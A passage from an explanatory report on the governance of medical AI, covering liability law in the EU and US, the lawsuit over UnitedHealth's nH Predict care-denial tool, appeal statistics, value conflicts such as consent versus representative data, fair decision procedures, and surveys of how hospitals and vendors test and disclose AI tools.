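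A missed case also does not prove that the tool is defective. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and anyone who read the test results would expect a tool with 80% sensitivity to miss some cases. The patient has a better argument if the developer concealed the tool's lower sensitivity for group B or failed to supply an update that would have corrected it.

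The new rules leave out many patients. Tools already on the market stay under the 1985 directive unless someone modifies them substantially. A hospital that only uses a tool is not normally liable under the new rules. Nor can people claim under them if they lost money but were not injured, such as a patient who paid for care that an insurer refused to cover. A separate AI Liability Directive, proposed in 2022, would have made claims based on fault easier through disclosure duties and a presumption of causation. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so that October. Anyone suing a hospital for careless use of AI therefore depends on national law.

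Patients can generally bring claims under the directive up to ten years after a product reaches the market, or 25 years if an injury is slow to appear. A hospital that deletes its tool's logs after a year may destroy evidence a patient needs, and perhaps evidence it needs to defend itself.

### Malpractice and product claims in the United States

US malpractice law compares a doctor's conduct with that of a reasonably competent colleague. Following an AI system's bad advice is not an automatic defence, because a competent doctor might have noticed the mistake. If a tool becomes part of ordinary good care, ignoring its correct advice could be negligent too.

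Patients face more obstacles when they sue developers. Courts have often hesitated to treat software as a product. In many states the patient must also show that a safer design was feasible, which is difficult without access to the model. A developer may argue that it only had to warn the doctor, not the patient. Federal law blocks many state claims over devices that passed the FDA's most demanding review, but the FDA has authorized most AI devices through a less demanding route that gives their makers less protection.

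### The case over UnitedHealth's nH Predict

The best-known US lawsuit over AI in health care concerns an insurer's refusal to pay for care. Gene Lokken, aged 91, fell at home in Wisconsin in 2022 and fractured his leg and ankle, and his doctor recommended physical therapy (Wisconsin Law Journal, 2025). Lokken had a Medicare Advantage plan, a privately run alternative to the US government's insurance for older people. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped (Potter, 2026, *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*). His family paid for almost a year of care until he died. McKnight’s, a trade publication on long-term care, reported that he and the other original plaintiff lost their appeals.

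His estate sued in November 2023. The *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) describes nH Predict as a model that compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with a database of six million patients to predict how long the patient will need care. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth let these predictions override doctors, and that staff refused requests to see the reports because they were proprietary. They also allege that when patients won an appeal, the insurer immediately requested new medical records to start the process again. If so, winning an appeal might extend a patient's coverage only briefly.

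UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) denies these allegations. Optum, another part of the company, has said that the tool is a guide to what care a patient may need and that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the plan's terms, according to *Judge denies UnitedHealth’s bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*, from Becker’s.

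In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let two continue, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. UnitedHealth's plan documents had promised that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions, so the remaining claims depend on whether it kept that promise, not on how accurate nH Predict's forecasts were.

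The case also shows that a court can make a company disclose information about its AI tool, though slowly and within limits. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how nH Predict works, whether it was meant to replace doctors' decisions, what the company's AI review board knew, and how managers evaluated the staff who recommended care. UnitedHealth does not have to disclose the tool's source code, data, rules or medical guidelines. That seems reasonable for a dispute about a promise, but a patient trying to prove that the model was faulty would need some of that material. The order also cites a Senate investigation which found that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. The timing suggests a link, but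 the company could have changed other policies at the same time.

The plaintiffs want either the premiums they overpaid or their losses from the broken contract (*Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion*, 2026). In September 2026 the US District Court for the District of Minnesota allowed UnitedHealth to add a "filed-rate" defence, which bars claims that would in effect change a price that regulators have approved (*Scheduling Order*, 2026). In May the court had given the plaintiffs until 31 December to ask to represent all affected patients, and had set December 2027 for the case to be ready for trial (*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, 2026), though those dates may have moved since. Even on that timetable, a trial would begin more than five years after Lokken's rehabilitation payments stopped.

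### How many refused patients appeal

An appeal is much faster than a lawsuit, but few patients make one. Potter, a former insurance executive and a critic of the industry, gives figures for all Medicare Advantage insurers in 2023. The last three rows follow from them:

| | Number | Per 1,000 refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for approval in advance | Nearly 50 million | |
| Refused | 3.2 million | 1,000 |
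| Appealed (about 12%) | About 384,000 | 120 |
| Overturned (just over 80% of appeals) | About 307,000 | 96 |
| Upheld on appeal | About 77,000 | 24 |
| Never appealed | About 2.8 million | 880 |

The pattern was much the same in 2024. According to the health policy research group KFF, insurers refused about 4.1 million requests, patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the refusals, and about 81% of those appeals succeeded.

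The 80% success rate on appeal cannot be applied to all refusals, because people are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case, and some win because their doctor supplies a missing document. But if even a quarter of the unchallenged refusals in 2023 were wrong, that would be about 700,000, more than twice the number that patients had overturned. A regulator could estimate the share that were wrong to within roughly five percentage points by asking independent doctors to review about 400 unchallenged refusals chosen at random.

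These figures also provide little information about AI in particular. They cover every kind of request, whether or not software played a part, and omit decisions to stop paying partway through a stay, as happened to Lokken.

The lawsuit's own figures are weaker. The plaintiffs allege that nH Predict has a "90% error rate", but they base this on the share of appealed refusals that were reversed, and they state that share only "upon information and belief". For their claim that about 0.2% of patients appeal, they cite a study of 2021 Affordable Care Act marketplace plans, which are a different kind of insurance. The Medicare Advantage appeal rate of 12% is about 60 times higher, though most refusals still go unexamined.

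### Fault, strict liability and no-fault funds

People injured by medical AI could be compensated under three kinds of rule:

| | What the patient must show | Who pays | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault liability | Someone's carelessness caused the injury | The careless clinician, hospital or developer | The patient may be unable to prove it, or nobody was careless |
| Strict product liability | A defect caused the injury | The developer | A harmful error is not always a defect |
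| No-fault fund | The injury meets the fund's definition | Taxpayers, hospitals or developers, through the fund | Little pressure to prevent injuries |

Fault liability gives everyone a reason to be careful, and when a court finds carelessness, the patient learns who wronged them. But a patient can be badly hurt even if the developer tested the tool properly, the hospital monitored it and the nurse acted sensibly, so that no one is at fault. Strict liability puts the cost on the company that profits from the tool and knows most about it. Critics worry that this will discourage useful products. This concern is partly valid for small developers, though insurance would spread the cost.

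A no-fault fund avoids most disputes about blame. New Zealand has used one for decades to compensate people injured by medical treatment, and the United States compensates people for certain vaccine injuries with money from a tax on each dose. WHO's experts raised the idea of such funds for medical AI in their 2021 guidance. In the group B example, a fund could pay all 20 patients without anyone having to work out which nine the fault had injured.

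The fund would still need rules about which injuries it covers. If it covered only those caused by AI, a patient whose sepsis the tool missed would receive compensation while one whose sepsis a nurse missed would have to sue, and families would argue over which had happened. A fund for all treatment injuries, as in New Zealand, is fairer and simpler, but also a much larger reform. Either kind could charge developers and hospitals more when their tools injure more people, which would restore some of the pressure to prevent harm. It would also have to publish its findings, because otherwise a faulty tool could stay in use.

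For injuries, the best combination seems to be strict liability for developers and a general fund, where a country can afford it, with fault claims kept for serious carelessness. But none of these rules would return a patient like Lokken to rehabilitation while it could still help. That would require the insurer to keep paying until an independent doctor had decided the appeal, even though it would sometimes pay for care the patient did not need.

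## Deciding between goods that conflict

An insurer that keeps paying until an appeal is over protects patients like Lokken, but spends money that could have paid for someone else's care. Value frameworks contain many such conflicts, and naming the values does not settle them. Palmer and Schwan (2023) point out in *More Process, Less Principles* that the EU's expert guidelines on trustworthy AI explicitly leave their four principles unranked. A hospital that finds two of them in conflict has to get its ranking from somewhere else.

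### Three kinds of conflict

*Medical AI, Categories of Value Conflict, and Conflict Bypasses* (Victor and Bélisle-Pipon, 2024) reports 44 conflicts between values from the scoping review that found 100 values in 115 articles. The most discussed conflict, between accuracy and transparency, appears in sixteen articles. The usual argument is that a model simple enough for a person to follow will miss patterns that a more complex one would use, so it makes more mistakes.

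Victor and Bélisle-Pipon sort the conflicts into three kinds. Some are between values that one person holds. A navigation aid for people with dementia can let users choose their own way, which may lead them into traffic, or direct every step, but most users would want both freedom and safety. Other conflicts arise between people or groups, as when radiologists want a system they can check and their patients want the most accurate one. People can also disagree about what a value means. One person may take privacy from a care robot to mean that it stays out of the bedroom, and another that it stores no recordings. The dispute over which statistical measure of fairness to use is partly a disagreement about what fairness means.

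The kind of conflict affects who can settle it. When one patient's own values conflict, a doctor can let that patient decide, but no single patient can decide for everyone who shares a tool.

### Consent against representative data

Lists of values often include both consent and representative data, which can conflict. *Listening to Patients' Voices on the Use of AI in Health Care* (2025), a patient survey, calls for large, diverse datasets to reduce bias and for explicit consent "at the core of all efforts" to develop healthcare AI.

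Suppose the developer of the invented sepsis tool wants a year of the hospital's records for retraining, and the hospital asks every patient for permission. In a harsher version of the earlier retraining example, 60% of group A agree but only 30% of group B do:

| | Group A | Group B | Group B's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All admissions | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10% |
| Patients who agree | 5,400 | 300 | 5.3% |
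| Patients with sepsis who agree | 270 | 15 | 5.3% |

Group B's share of the data falls from 10% to 5.3%, and the number of sepsis cases may matter even more. With 50 cases in group B, the developer could measure a sensitivity of 60% to within about 14 percentage points. With 15 cases the margin is about 25 points, so the developer could hardly tell whether retraining had helped. Respecting each patient's decision therefore makes it harder to correct the tool's bias against group B.

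*Opt-In and Opt-Out Consent Procedures* (de Man, Wieland-Jorna and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 15 studies of consent to the reuse of health records. Only one of them randomly assigned people to opt-in or opt-out. In that study, Australian researchers wrote to 1,129 mothers about linking their children's vaccination and hospital records. 21% of mothers agreed when they had to opt in, and 96% stayed in when they had to opt out. Under the opt-in procedure, mothers with a degree were about three times as likely to agree as those who left school at about 16. Education made no significant difference under the opt-out procedure.

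The evidence on ethnicity is mixed. In a New Zealand breast cancer register, about 10% of both Māori and European women had not consented or had never been asked, compared with 14% of Pacific women. A hospital therefore has to count refusals rather than assume that a minority will refuse more often.

### Ethical theories and weighted scores

One way to decide is to add an ethical theory that ranks the values. Jacobs, whose proposal Victor and Bélisle-Pipon discuss, uses the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's capabilities approach, which judges an arrangement by what it leaves people able to do and be. Under this approach, the dementia aid should favour freedom over safety if freedom left the user with more of the capabilities that matter. Designers then have a reason they can state and defend, but people who reject the theory will not accept it. The conflict may also recur between capabilities,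 because the dementia aid trades off bodily health against control over one's surroundings, and both are capabilities.

Burmeister, who studied technology for people with dementia, favours a weighted-point method. The people affected give each value a weight and score each option on each value, and someone adds up the weighted scores. Many people can take part, and anyone can see where they disagree. However, small changes in the weights can reverse the result. Suppose the hospital scores an opt-in procedure 9 out of 10 for patients' control and 3 for representative data, and an opt-out procedure 5 and 8. With equal weights, the opt-out procedure wins by 6.5 to 6. If control gets 60% of the weight, the opt-in procedure wins by 6.6 to 6.2. The hospital still has to choose the weights, and if it averaged them over all its patients, group B would have only a tenth of the influence.

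### Citizens' juries

A citizens' jury gives ordinary people evidence and time to discuss it before they vote. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) describes two juries, in Manchester and Coventry, each with 18 members who roughly matched the English population. Over five days the jurors heard expert witnesses and compared three hypothetical systems. One was more accurate than human experts but gave no explanation. Another gave a full explanation but was less accurate than experts, and the third fell between them in both accuracy and explanation.

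| Use | Jurors who chose the most accurate system (of 36) |
|---|---|
| Diagnosing stroke | 31 (86%) |
| Matching donated kidneys to patients | 33 (92%) |
| Screening job applicants | 9 (25%) |
| Decisions about offenders | 8 (22%) |

One jury group wrote of the kidney system, "When you win the lottery you just need to know that you won". Jurors valued explanations more when people could use them, for example to improve their next job application, so they seem to have treated explanation largely as a means to an end.

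These votes are good evidence that informed members of the public will often put accuracy first in medicine. *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reports survey experiments that also support this. But the organisers chose the accuracy levels to make the options clearly different, so the votes do not show how large a gain in accuracy must be to justify losing the explanation. The witnesses may also have influenced the results. In the medical cases, jurors heard from a stroke support worker and a patient waiting for a kidney, while in the other cases they heard from people who would use the systems, such as recruitment staff.

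A jury could also consider the consent problem, but if its 18 members matched the hospital's patients, only about two would be from group B. The hospital would need to recruit more people from group B, since the decision affects them most.

### Fair procedure

Nyrup (2021), in *From General Principles to Procedural Values*, explains why individual consent cannot settle a conflict like this one. Consent works when the trade-off is between one patient's own values, but the make-up of a dataset depends on everyone's combined choices. One refusal in group B hardly changes the tool, while 700 refusals change it a great deal. Requiring everyone to agree would let one person deprive all the others of a benefit. Simple majority rule is no better, because a minority may have good reasons that the majority does not share. In the 1980s, for example, gay activists resisted reporting HIV infections by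 name because a breach of privacy was more likely to lead to discrimination than with other diseases.

Nyrup recommends accountability for reasonableness, a procedure that Norman Daniels and James Sabin designed for decisions about rationing health care. It separates whether a decision is right from whether it is legitimate. Someone can accept an acquittal after a fair trial and still believe that the defendant did it. Daniels and Sabin set four conditions for a legitimate decision:

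- **Publicity.** The hospital publishes its reasons.
- **Relevance.** Fair-minded people who want terms that everyone can accept would agree that those reasons bear on the question. In setting an alert threshold, nurses' time would count, but a wish to please the supplier would not.
- **Revision and appeals.** People can challenge the decision, and the hospital can change it in the light of new evidence or arguments.
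- **Enforcement.** Voluntary or public regulation ensures that the hospital meets the other three conditions.

The procedure's main attraction is that nobody has to agree on a general ranking of values first. Health institutions have used it for rationing, and researchers have studied how acceptable decision-makers in several countries find it. But a committee could meet all four conditions and still choose badly, and it has wide freedom to decide which reasons are relevant. A right of appeal also does little for patients who never use it, as the figures on insurers' refusals suggest. Later writers have therefore added the conditions of inclusiveness, meaning that everyone affected must have a say, and empowerment, meaning that the organisers must actively make up for differences in knowledge and power.

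Palmer and Schwan propose a similar process for hospitals and nursing homes that buy AI and robots. Patients and carers deliberate alongside staff, within the law and professional codes, and clinicians and managers remain responsible for the result. They propose this partly because a general list can leave out what matters locally. In a nursing home that is considering companion robots, staff may worry most about the loss of human contact, yet Palmer and Schwan found no general framework that included caring.

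### Collective reflective equilibrium

A fair procedure can make a decision legitimate, but it offers limited guidance on what to decide. Collective reflective equilibrium aims to provide more. In the version that Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021) set out in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, policymakers proceed roughly as follows:

1. They collect the public's views and screen out unreliable ones, such as answers that change with the wording of the question.
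2. They compare the remaining views with several serious ethical theories, as well as with principles and professional guidelines.
3. They reject any view that most of the theories reject, however popular it is, and look for a policy that both the public and a range of theories support.

Savulescu (2025), in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics*, describes a rescuer who can reach either a lifeboat with one sailor or one with five. In a survey, 107 of 109 people said they would save the five. Utilitarians agree, because more people survive. Contractualists, who ask what people would choose if they did not know which sailor they would be, also agree, because saving the five gives each person a five-in-six chance of survival. A strict egalitarian would toss a coin to give all six an even chance. Most respondents and two of the three theories favour saving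 the five, which makes that the more plausible policy.

Probably no one needed a new method for that case. The method is less helpful when the theories divide more evenly, and Savulescu and colleagues admit that they have no ready procedure for handling a widespread view that some theories support and others reject. In 2025 Savulescu still described how to choose between revising the theory and revising the intuition as "work to be done". The consent problem seems to be such a case. A utilitarian would probably favour an opt-out procedure because it should produce a better tool. A Kantian might insist on permission, because using someone's record without it treats that person merely as a means to other people's benefit.

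### Letting patients set the priorities

Designers can avoid some conflicts by letting each user decide. The dementia aid could have one setting for more freedom and another for more safety, and the user or family could switch between them as the illness progresses. McDougall proposed this approach, called value-flexible design, for cancer treatment. It suits conflicts between people with different priorities, as long as one person's choice does not determine what another gets.

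It does not help someone who wants two things that the technology cannot combine, such as a full explanation and the highest possible accuracy. It also cannot solve the consent problem, because each patient can choose only what happens to their own record, not how well the resulting tool works for group B.

### Changing the means

Some conflicts disappear when people ask what each value is for. If a hospital wants transparency only so that someone will answer for a system's performance, it can look for another way to achieve that and keep the more accurate but less transparent model.

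*The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2019) describes Sepsis Watch, a tool that Duke University's health system built around a model that nobody can readily interpret. The team made itself accountable by other means. It registered a clinical trial with its outcomes stated in advance, and discussed switching the tool off if care did not improve. An outside board oversaw safety, and a committee of hospital leaders met monthly to deal with staff's concerns. Clinicians received a one-page "Model Facts" sheet describing how well the model had performed and where they should not use it. When the tool flagged a patient, a nurse phoned the doctor, who made the diagnosis.

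This is a persuasive example of accountability without an interpretable model, but the people who built the tool wrote the account, and the results of the trial were not yet available. The arrangements also mostly made the team answerable to the hospital. If the tool missed a patient and the family asked why, they could not get a reason from the model.

Changing the means therefore fails when the value is also an end. Victor and Bélisle-Pipon note that people may want transparency in one case for the sake of accountability, and in another because patients deserve to understand a system that affects them. An outside safety board can provide accountability but not that understanding. Changing the means also fails when both sides of the conflict are ends, as freedom and safety arguably are for the person with dementia. Sometimes there is no other means. A care robot has to watch a person to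 detect falls, so deleting the video each night would not satisfy someone who objects to being observed at all.

### Settling the conflict over the hospital's data

In the invented hospital's case, representative data is a means of making the tool work for group B. Consent is at least partly an end in itself, so the hospital should first look for other ways to get good data, or for ways to do without it.

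It could start by changing how it asks for consent. In the opt-in studies that de Man and colleagues reviewed, the average consent rate was 57% for requests by post and 86% for spoken requests. The studies covered different patients and purposes, so the method may not explain the whole difference. But if spoken requests raised group B's consent rate to 60%, the same as group A's, group B's share of the data would return to 10%.

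The developer could also count each of the 300 group B records twice. That would restore the 10% share, but the data would still describe only 300 people, who may differ from those who refused. In the New Zealand register, 13% of the patients without recorded consent had cancer that had spread, compared with 3% of those who had consented. Pooling data with three similar hospitals would provide 1,200 group B records, but still only from people who had agreed.

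Finding out why patients refuse may help more. Stanciuc reported in *Health minister says mistrust of Palantir is pushing NHS patients* (2026) that about 60,000 more NHS patients withdrew their data from research and planning within four months, and that a UK health minister blamed mistrust of Palantir, a US data company. If group B's patients object to the developer rather than the research, the hospital could keep the records on its own computers or choose another developer.

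These steps might remove most of the conflict. If they don't, the hospital has to choose between respecting patients' control over their records and giving group B equally good care. According to de Man and colleagues, the code of conduct for Dutch researchers addresses this kind of conflict by letting them use records without permission if asking would produce a selective response that they could not correct for. The research must also be in the public interest, the data must have safeguards, and the patients must not have objected.

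That compromise seems reasonable for a study of why the tool misses sepsis in group B. It is harder to justify when the records go to a company to improve a product it sells, even though group B might benefit.

An opt-out procedure can also produce biased data. In June 2021, after the UK government announced a central database of family doctors' records, 1.3 million people in England opted out. In *NHS national data opt-outs*, Tazare, Henderson and colleagues (2024) found that this raised the share of patients who had opted out from 2.8% to 5.0%, with local rates between 2% and 11%. Researchers cannot correct for the resulting bias with the data they have, because they cannot see the missing records.

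The hospital should therefore make the choice through a fair procedure in which group B has far more than a tenth of the seats. Group B's patients have the most at stake on both sides, since the decision concerns their records and the tool misses more of their sepsis cases. If they want the hospital to keep asking permission, it should, even if the tool improves more slowly. Meanwhile, the hospital could lower the alert threshold for group B, if the law allows, since that requires no new training data.

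## Checking whether hospitals and developers do what the lists say

If the invented hospital decides, after a fair procedure, to lower its alert threshold for group B, someone still has to check that it did so and that the tool now catches more of the group's sepsis cases. Researchers who study whether organisations follow value frameworks seldom check practice this directly. They mostly read papers, survey hospitals or search vendors' websites, so they learn what people report about their practice and only indirectly what they do.

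### Papers on hospital AI

*Responsible artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Ihaddouchen, Buijsman and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 673 papers on AI in hospitals and recorded which of WHO's six principles each discussed in depth. Only 44 developed a particular system.

| WHO principle | All 673 papers | The 44 that developed a system |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 42% | 12 (27%) |
| Well-being and safety | 26% | 5 (11%) |
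| Transparency | 45% | 21 (48%) |
| Responsibility and accountability | 29% | 3 (7%) |
| Inclusiveness and equity | 49% | 16 (36%) |
| Responsiveness and sustainability | 6% | 0 |

A discussion counted as in-depth if it included extended reasoning or examples, or if the principle shaped the study itself. One team met this standard for transparency by designing a model of deaths in intensive care that shows how the importance of each measurement changes over time. None of the 44 systems had reached routine use. The most advanced had run on live data without becoming part of clinicians' work.

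The papers discussed an average of 2.0 principles in depth both before and after WHO published its guidance in 2021. This is a little discouraging, but it is weak evidence that the guidance had no effect, because the search ended in December 2023, about two and a half years after publication, and some of the later papers probably describe projects that began before the guidance came out. A paper that deals thoroughly with one principle may also be more useful than one that touches on all six.

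Ihaddouchen and colleagues included only papers that mentioned at least one principle, so hospital AI research as a whole pays less attention to ethics than these figures suggest. But they found the principles by searching for keywords used in an ethical context, so a developer who tested a system carefully and called the work "validation" might not have been counted as discussing safety.

### What US hospitals report

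Surveys of hospitals get closer to practice. Nong and colleagues (2025) analysed responses from 2,425 US hospitals to a 2023 survey, according to the University of Minnesota School of Public Health. The University of Minnesota reports that 61% of hospitals had evaluated their predictive models for accuracy and 44% for bias. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, added the next year's results for hospitals that use such models:

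| Tested on data from the hospital or its health system | All or most models, 2023 | All or most models, 2024 | At least a few models, 2024 | Did not know, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 63% | 71% | 82% | 15% |
| Bias | 44% | 57% | 74% | 21% |
| Performance after installation | Not asked | 58% | 79% | 18% |

In the US, 58% of hospitals monitor all or most of their AI models after installation, and 79% monitor at least a few. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a 2026 review, wrongly gives 58% as the share that monitor their AI.

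Hospitals reported on themselves, and only 51% responded in 2024. Chang and colleagues weighted the results to account for differences between hospitals that responded and those that did not, but hospitals that neglect their AI may also be less likely to answer a survey about it. The survey was meant for whoever knew most about the hospital's information technology, usually the chief information officer, yet at about one hospital in five that person did not know whether anyone had checked the models for bias.

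The question also covered only whether a test took place, not the result. If the invented hospital found that its tool was less sensitive for group B, filed the report and did nothing, it could still truthfully answer yes.

Independent hospitals are much less likely to test their predictive AI than hospitals that belong to larger systems. In 2024, 41% of independent hospitals with predictive AI had tested all or most of their models for accuracy, compared with 76% of hospitals in systems. The figures for bias testing were 31% and 62%. The gap in accuracy testing had widened since 2023 because hospitals in systems improved and independent ones did not.

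Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, found that 77% of hospitals used generative AI in 2025, more than double the share in 2024. The most common use was note-taking during consultations. The testing rates above may not apply to generative AI, because they come from questions about predictive models and this paper covers adoption rather than testing.

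### What developers publish

A hospital that cannot test a tool depends heavily on what the developer discloses. In *A trustworthy AI reality-check*, Fehr, Citro and colleagues (2024) looked for public information about 14 AI products for radiology. All 14 products had the CE mark, which is required for sale in the EU, and belonged to a medium-to-high risk class. The researchers drew up 55 questions from ethical guidelines and reporting standards, and gave one point for each full answer and half a point for each partial one. The median score was 29% of the available points, and scores ranged from 6% to 61%.

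Public documents fully described the intended use of 11 products and included some information about human oversight for 13. But seven products had no public information about their training data. Only one product had any public information about the harm a wrong diagnosis could cause, and its developer considered that harm negligible. No developer described how it would monitor its product for bias.

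A single researcher did the scoring, using information available in January 2023, and spent no more than ten minutes on each vendor's website. The researchers left out paywalled papers. Vendors may tell regulators and customers more than they tell the public, and may have published more since. A low score therefore shows that a patient or an outside researcher would have had trouble finding out whether a developer had addressed bias, not that the developer ignored it.

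Products whose developers had published scientific papers scored between 23% and 61%, while the others scored no more than 12%. A hospital could reasonably treat a lack of published studies as a warning, but it would need to assess the clinical evidence for a device separately.

### The Joint Commission's guidance and certification

US hospitals can now ask an outside body to assess how they manage AI. The Joint Commission, a nonprofit that sets standards for health care, evaluates more than 23,000 US organisations and programmes, according to its announcement of a partnership with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) (Joint Commission, 2025). In September 2025 the two organisations published *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*. It has seven elements:

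1. policies and a governance structure
2. patient privacy and transparency
3. data security and limits on data use
4. ongoing quality monitoring
5. voluntary, blinded reporting of safety events
6. assessment of risk and bias
7. education and training

In 2026 CHAI published playbooks that turn this guidance into more practical controls, based on workshops and feedback from more than 100 healthcare organisations. The Joint Commission then launched a voluntary certification. Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification* lists the certification's five areas as governance, data management, risk and bias reduction, monitoring and validation, and transparency with education and training.

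The guidance covers the six goods unevenly:

| Good | What a hospital should do under the guidance | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation before use | Ask how the vendor tested the tool, and whether it will validate the tool on a representative sample | Good, but with no minimum performance |
| Correcting dataset bias | Check for bias before and after installation, and address it "when possible" | Good, but with no maximum gap between groups |
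| Informed consent | Notify patients "when appropriate" and obtain consent "where and when relevant" | Partial, because the hospital decides when |
| Human supervision | Train users and encourage human judgement alongside AI | Slight, with no element of its own |
| Monitoring | Name who is responsible, and check tools more often if they affect clinical decisions | Good, but with no set interval |
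| Redress | Report safety events to an independent organisation, with identities removed | Almost none |

Reporting a safety event may help other hospitals prevent similar ones. But none of the seven elements requires a hospital to tell the harmed patient that AI was involved, explain what went wrong, reconsider a decision or offer compensation. None of the certification's five areas is named for redress, consent or human supervision, though the standards within an area could cover them. Hackensack Meridian Health's *HMH Becomes First Health System to Earn Responsible Use of AI* (2026) lists "oversight" among the things the Joint Commission reviewed, which might mean a clinician checking an AI system's outputs or only a committee overseeing the hospital's tools.

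The wording on consent is loose, so people can read it differently. According to National Law Review's *Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI Release First-of-Its-Kind Guidance* (2025), a law firm's summary, hospitals should include ways of obtaining consent when AI assists clinicians' treatment decisions. A hospital that relied on the summary might think it needed consent to run its sepsis tool, while one that read the original could decide that consent was not relevant.

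The certification assesses organisations, not their AI products. It also does not assess whether a use of AI is appropriate, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy & Bookman. The invented hospital might therefore earn the certificate for its committee, policies, dashboard and training while its tool still missed 40% of sepsis cases in group B.

There is a good case for assessing organisations, because a hospital may have dozens of tools that change every few months, and an inspector could not keep up with them. A well-run hospital should also find the problem in group B itself. But patients may take the certificate as a guarantee of the software. In the survey experiment *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, people preferred an AI tool that a local hospital had certified to an uncertified one. They were responding to certification of the tool itself,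 which the Joint Commission does not offer.

### Why practice falls short

Ihaddouchen and colleagues suggest that developers engage superficially with ethical principles because the guidelines are too abstract. That is plausible for a value such as sustainability, since few developers would know what to measure, but it is a poor explanation for missing tests of accuracy. Sensitivity has had an exact definition for decades, and the hospital survey mentioned it by name. The vendors in Fehr and colleagues' study had detailed reporting templates available but mostly did not use them.

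The cost of testing explains more. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that hospitals with higher profit margins, and those that built their own tools, were more likely to test locally. The gap between independent hospitals and those in systems also fits this explanation, though part of it may come from the wording of the question, which counted tests on data from the hospital "or health system". A system with 20 hospitals could run one test and all 20 could report it. But sharing a test this way also saves money that an independent hospital would have to spend.

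Fewer hospitals test for bias than for accuracy, even though testing for bias seems to take little extra work. Once the invented hospital has established which patients had sepsis and which of them the tool flagged, it can calculate sensitivity for each group in a few minutes. Some hospitals may not test for bias because they lack reliable records of ethnicity or have too few patients in each group for a useful result. Others have probably just not thought to split the figures by group.

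Companies may regard details of their algorithms and training data as trade secrets, which is a reasonable explanation for leaving them out. Secrecy does not explain why a vendor would not disclose whether patients agreed to the use of their scans, or which age groups were missing from its tests, since a competitor could do little with that information. A hospital can also test a tool without knowing the vendor's secrets, because it needs only the tool's outputs and its own patients' diagnoses.

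Fehr and colleagues think the main reason may be that nobody has to comply. When they did their study, registration in the EU's public device database was not yet compulsory, and only four of the 14 products were in it. This suggests they may be right, but the study had no comparison group of products that were legally required to register. The US survey provides some evidence against their explanation, because testing increased in a single year even though there was no general penalty for failing to test. However, the federal rule on discrimination by clinical decision tools came out in May 2024, while hospitals were answering the survey, so some may have begun testing for bias to prepare for it.

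Penalties could become stronger without a new law. The National Law Review article predicts that the Joint Commission will use its AI guidance in future accreditation surveys, and hospitals take those surveys seriously. Lawsuits are a less reliable threat because it is hard for patients to prove that an AI system caused an injury.

Finally, many lists address the wrong person. The 44 papers that reported developing a system fit this explanation quite well. They often discussed transparency and equity, which a developer can work on by changing a model or its data. They seldom discussed responsibility, much of which depends on contracts, staffing and complaints procedures at a hospital that may not have bought the system yet. A developer can do little with the statement that "someone must be accountable", but a named medical director with a deadline could act on it.

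Hospitals and developers fall short of the lists for different reasons. Cost seems to be the main obstacle for small hospitals, and shared testing would probably help them more than another set of principles. For vendors that leave out facts they already have, a legal duty to publish them or buyers who refuse to sign without them seem more promising.

### Whether a framework changes what people do

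Even a clear list addressed to the right people might have little effect on behaviour. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested this in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, using the code of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body for computer scientists. They asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to imagine joining a company as lead developer. Everyone read that the company had a strong ethical culture. About half, chosen at random, also read a short version of the code, with a link to the full text.

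The participants then decided what to do in 11 situations based largely on real dilemmas, such as how much data to collect about users. The researchers found no statistically significant difference between the two groups on any of the 11, for students or for professionals. The result was the same when they excluded students who had barely looked at the code.

This is good evidence that handing people a code does not transform their decisions, but weaker evidence that it has no effect at all. There were about 50 professionals in each group, so the experiment could easily have missed an effect of 15 or 20 percentage points on a single question. In one dilemma about intellectual property, 71% of the professionals who saw the code chose a particular option, compared with 50% of those who did not see it, and even that difference was not significant after the researchers allowed for the number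 of comparisons. Both groups had also read about the company's ethical standards, which may have made the control group more careful than usual. McNamara and colleagues note that earlier experiments in other fields had mixed results, with several finding fewer unethical decisions among people who had a code.

One unplanned comparison produced a clearer result. A situation in the questionnaire resembled the "Dieselgate" scandal, in which Volkswagen cars ran software that reduced emissions only during official tests. None of the nineteen students who mentioned the scandal afterwards had been willing to write such software. The other students were more willing. Perhaps knowing how a similar decision had ended made students more careful, but those who follow such news may already have cared more about ethics. Hospitals could cheaply try including real failures, such as the algorithm that predicted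 cost instead of need, in training for staff who buy or install AI.

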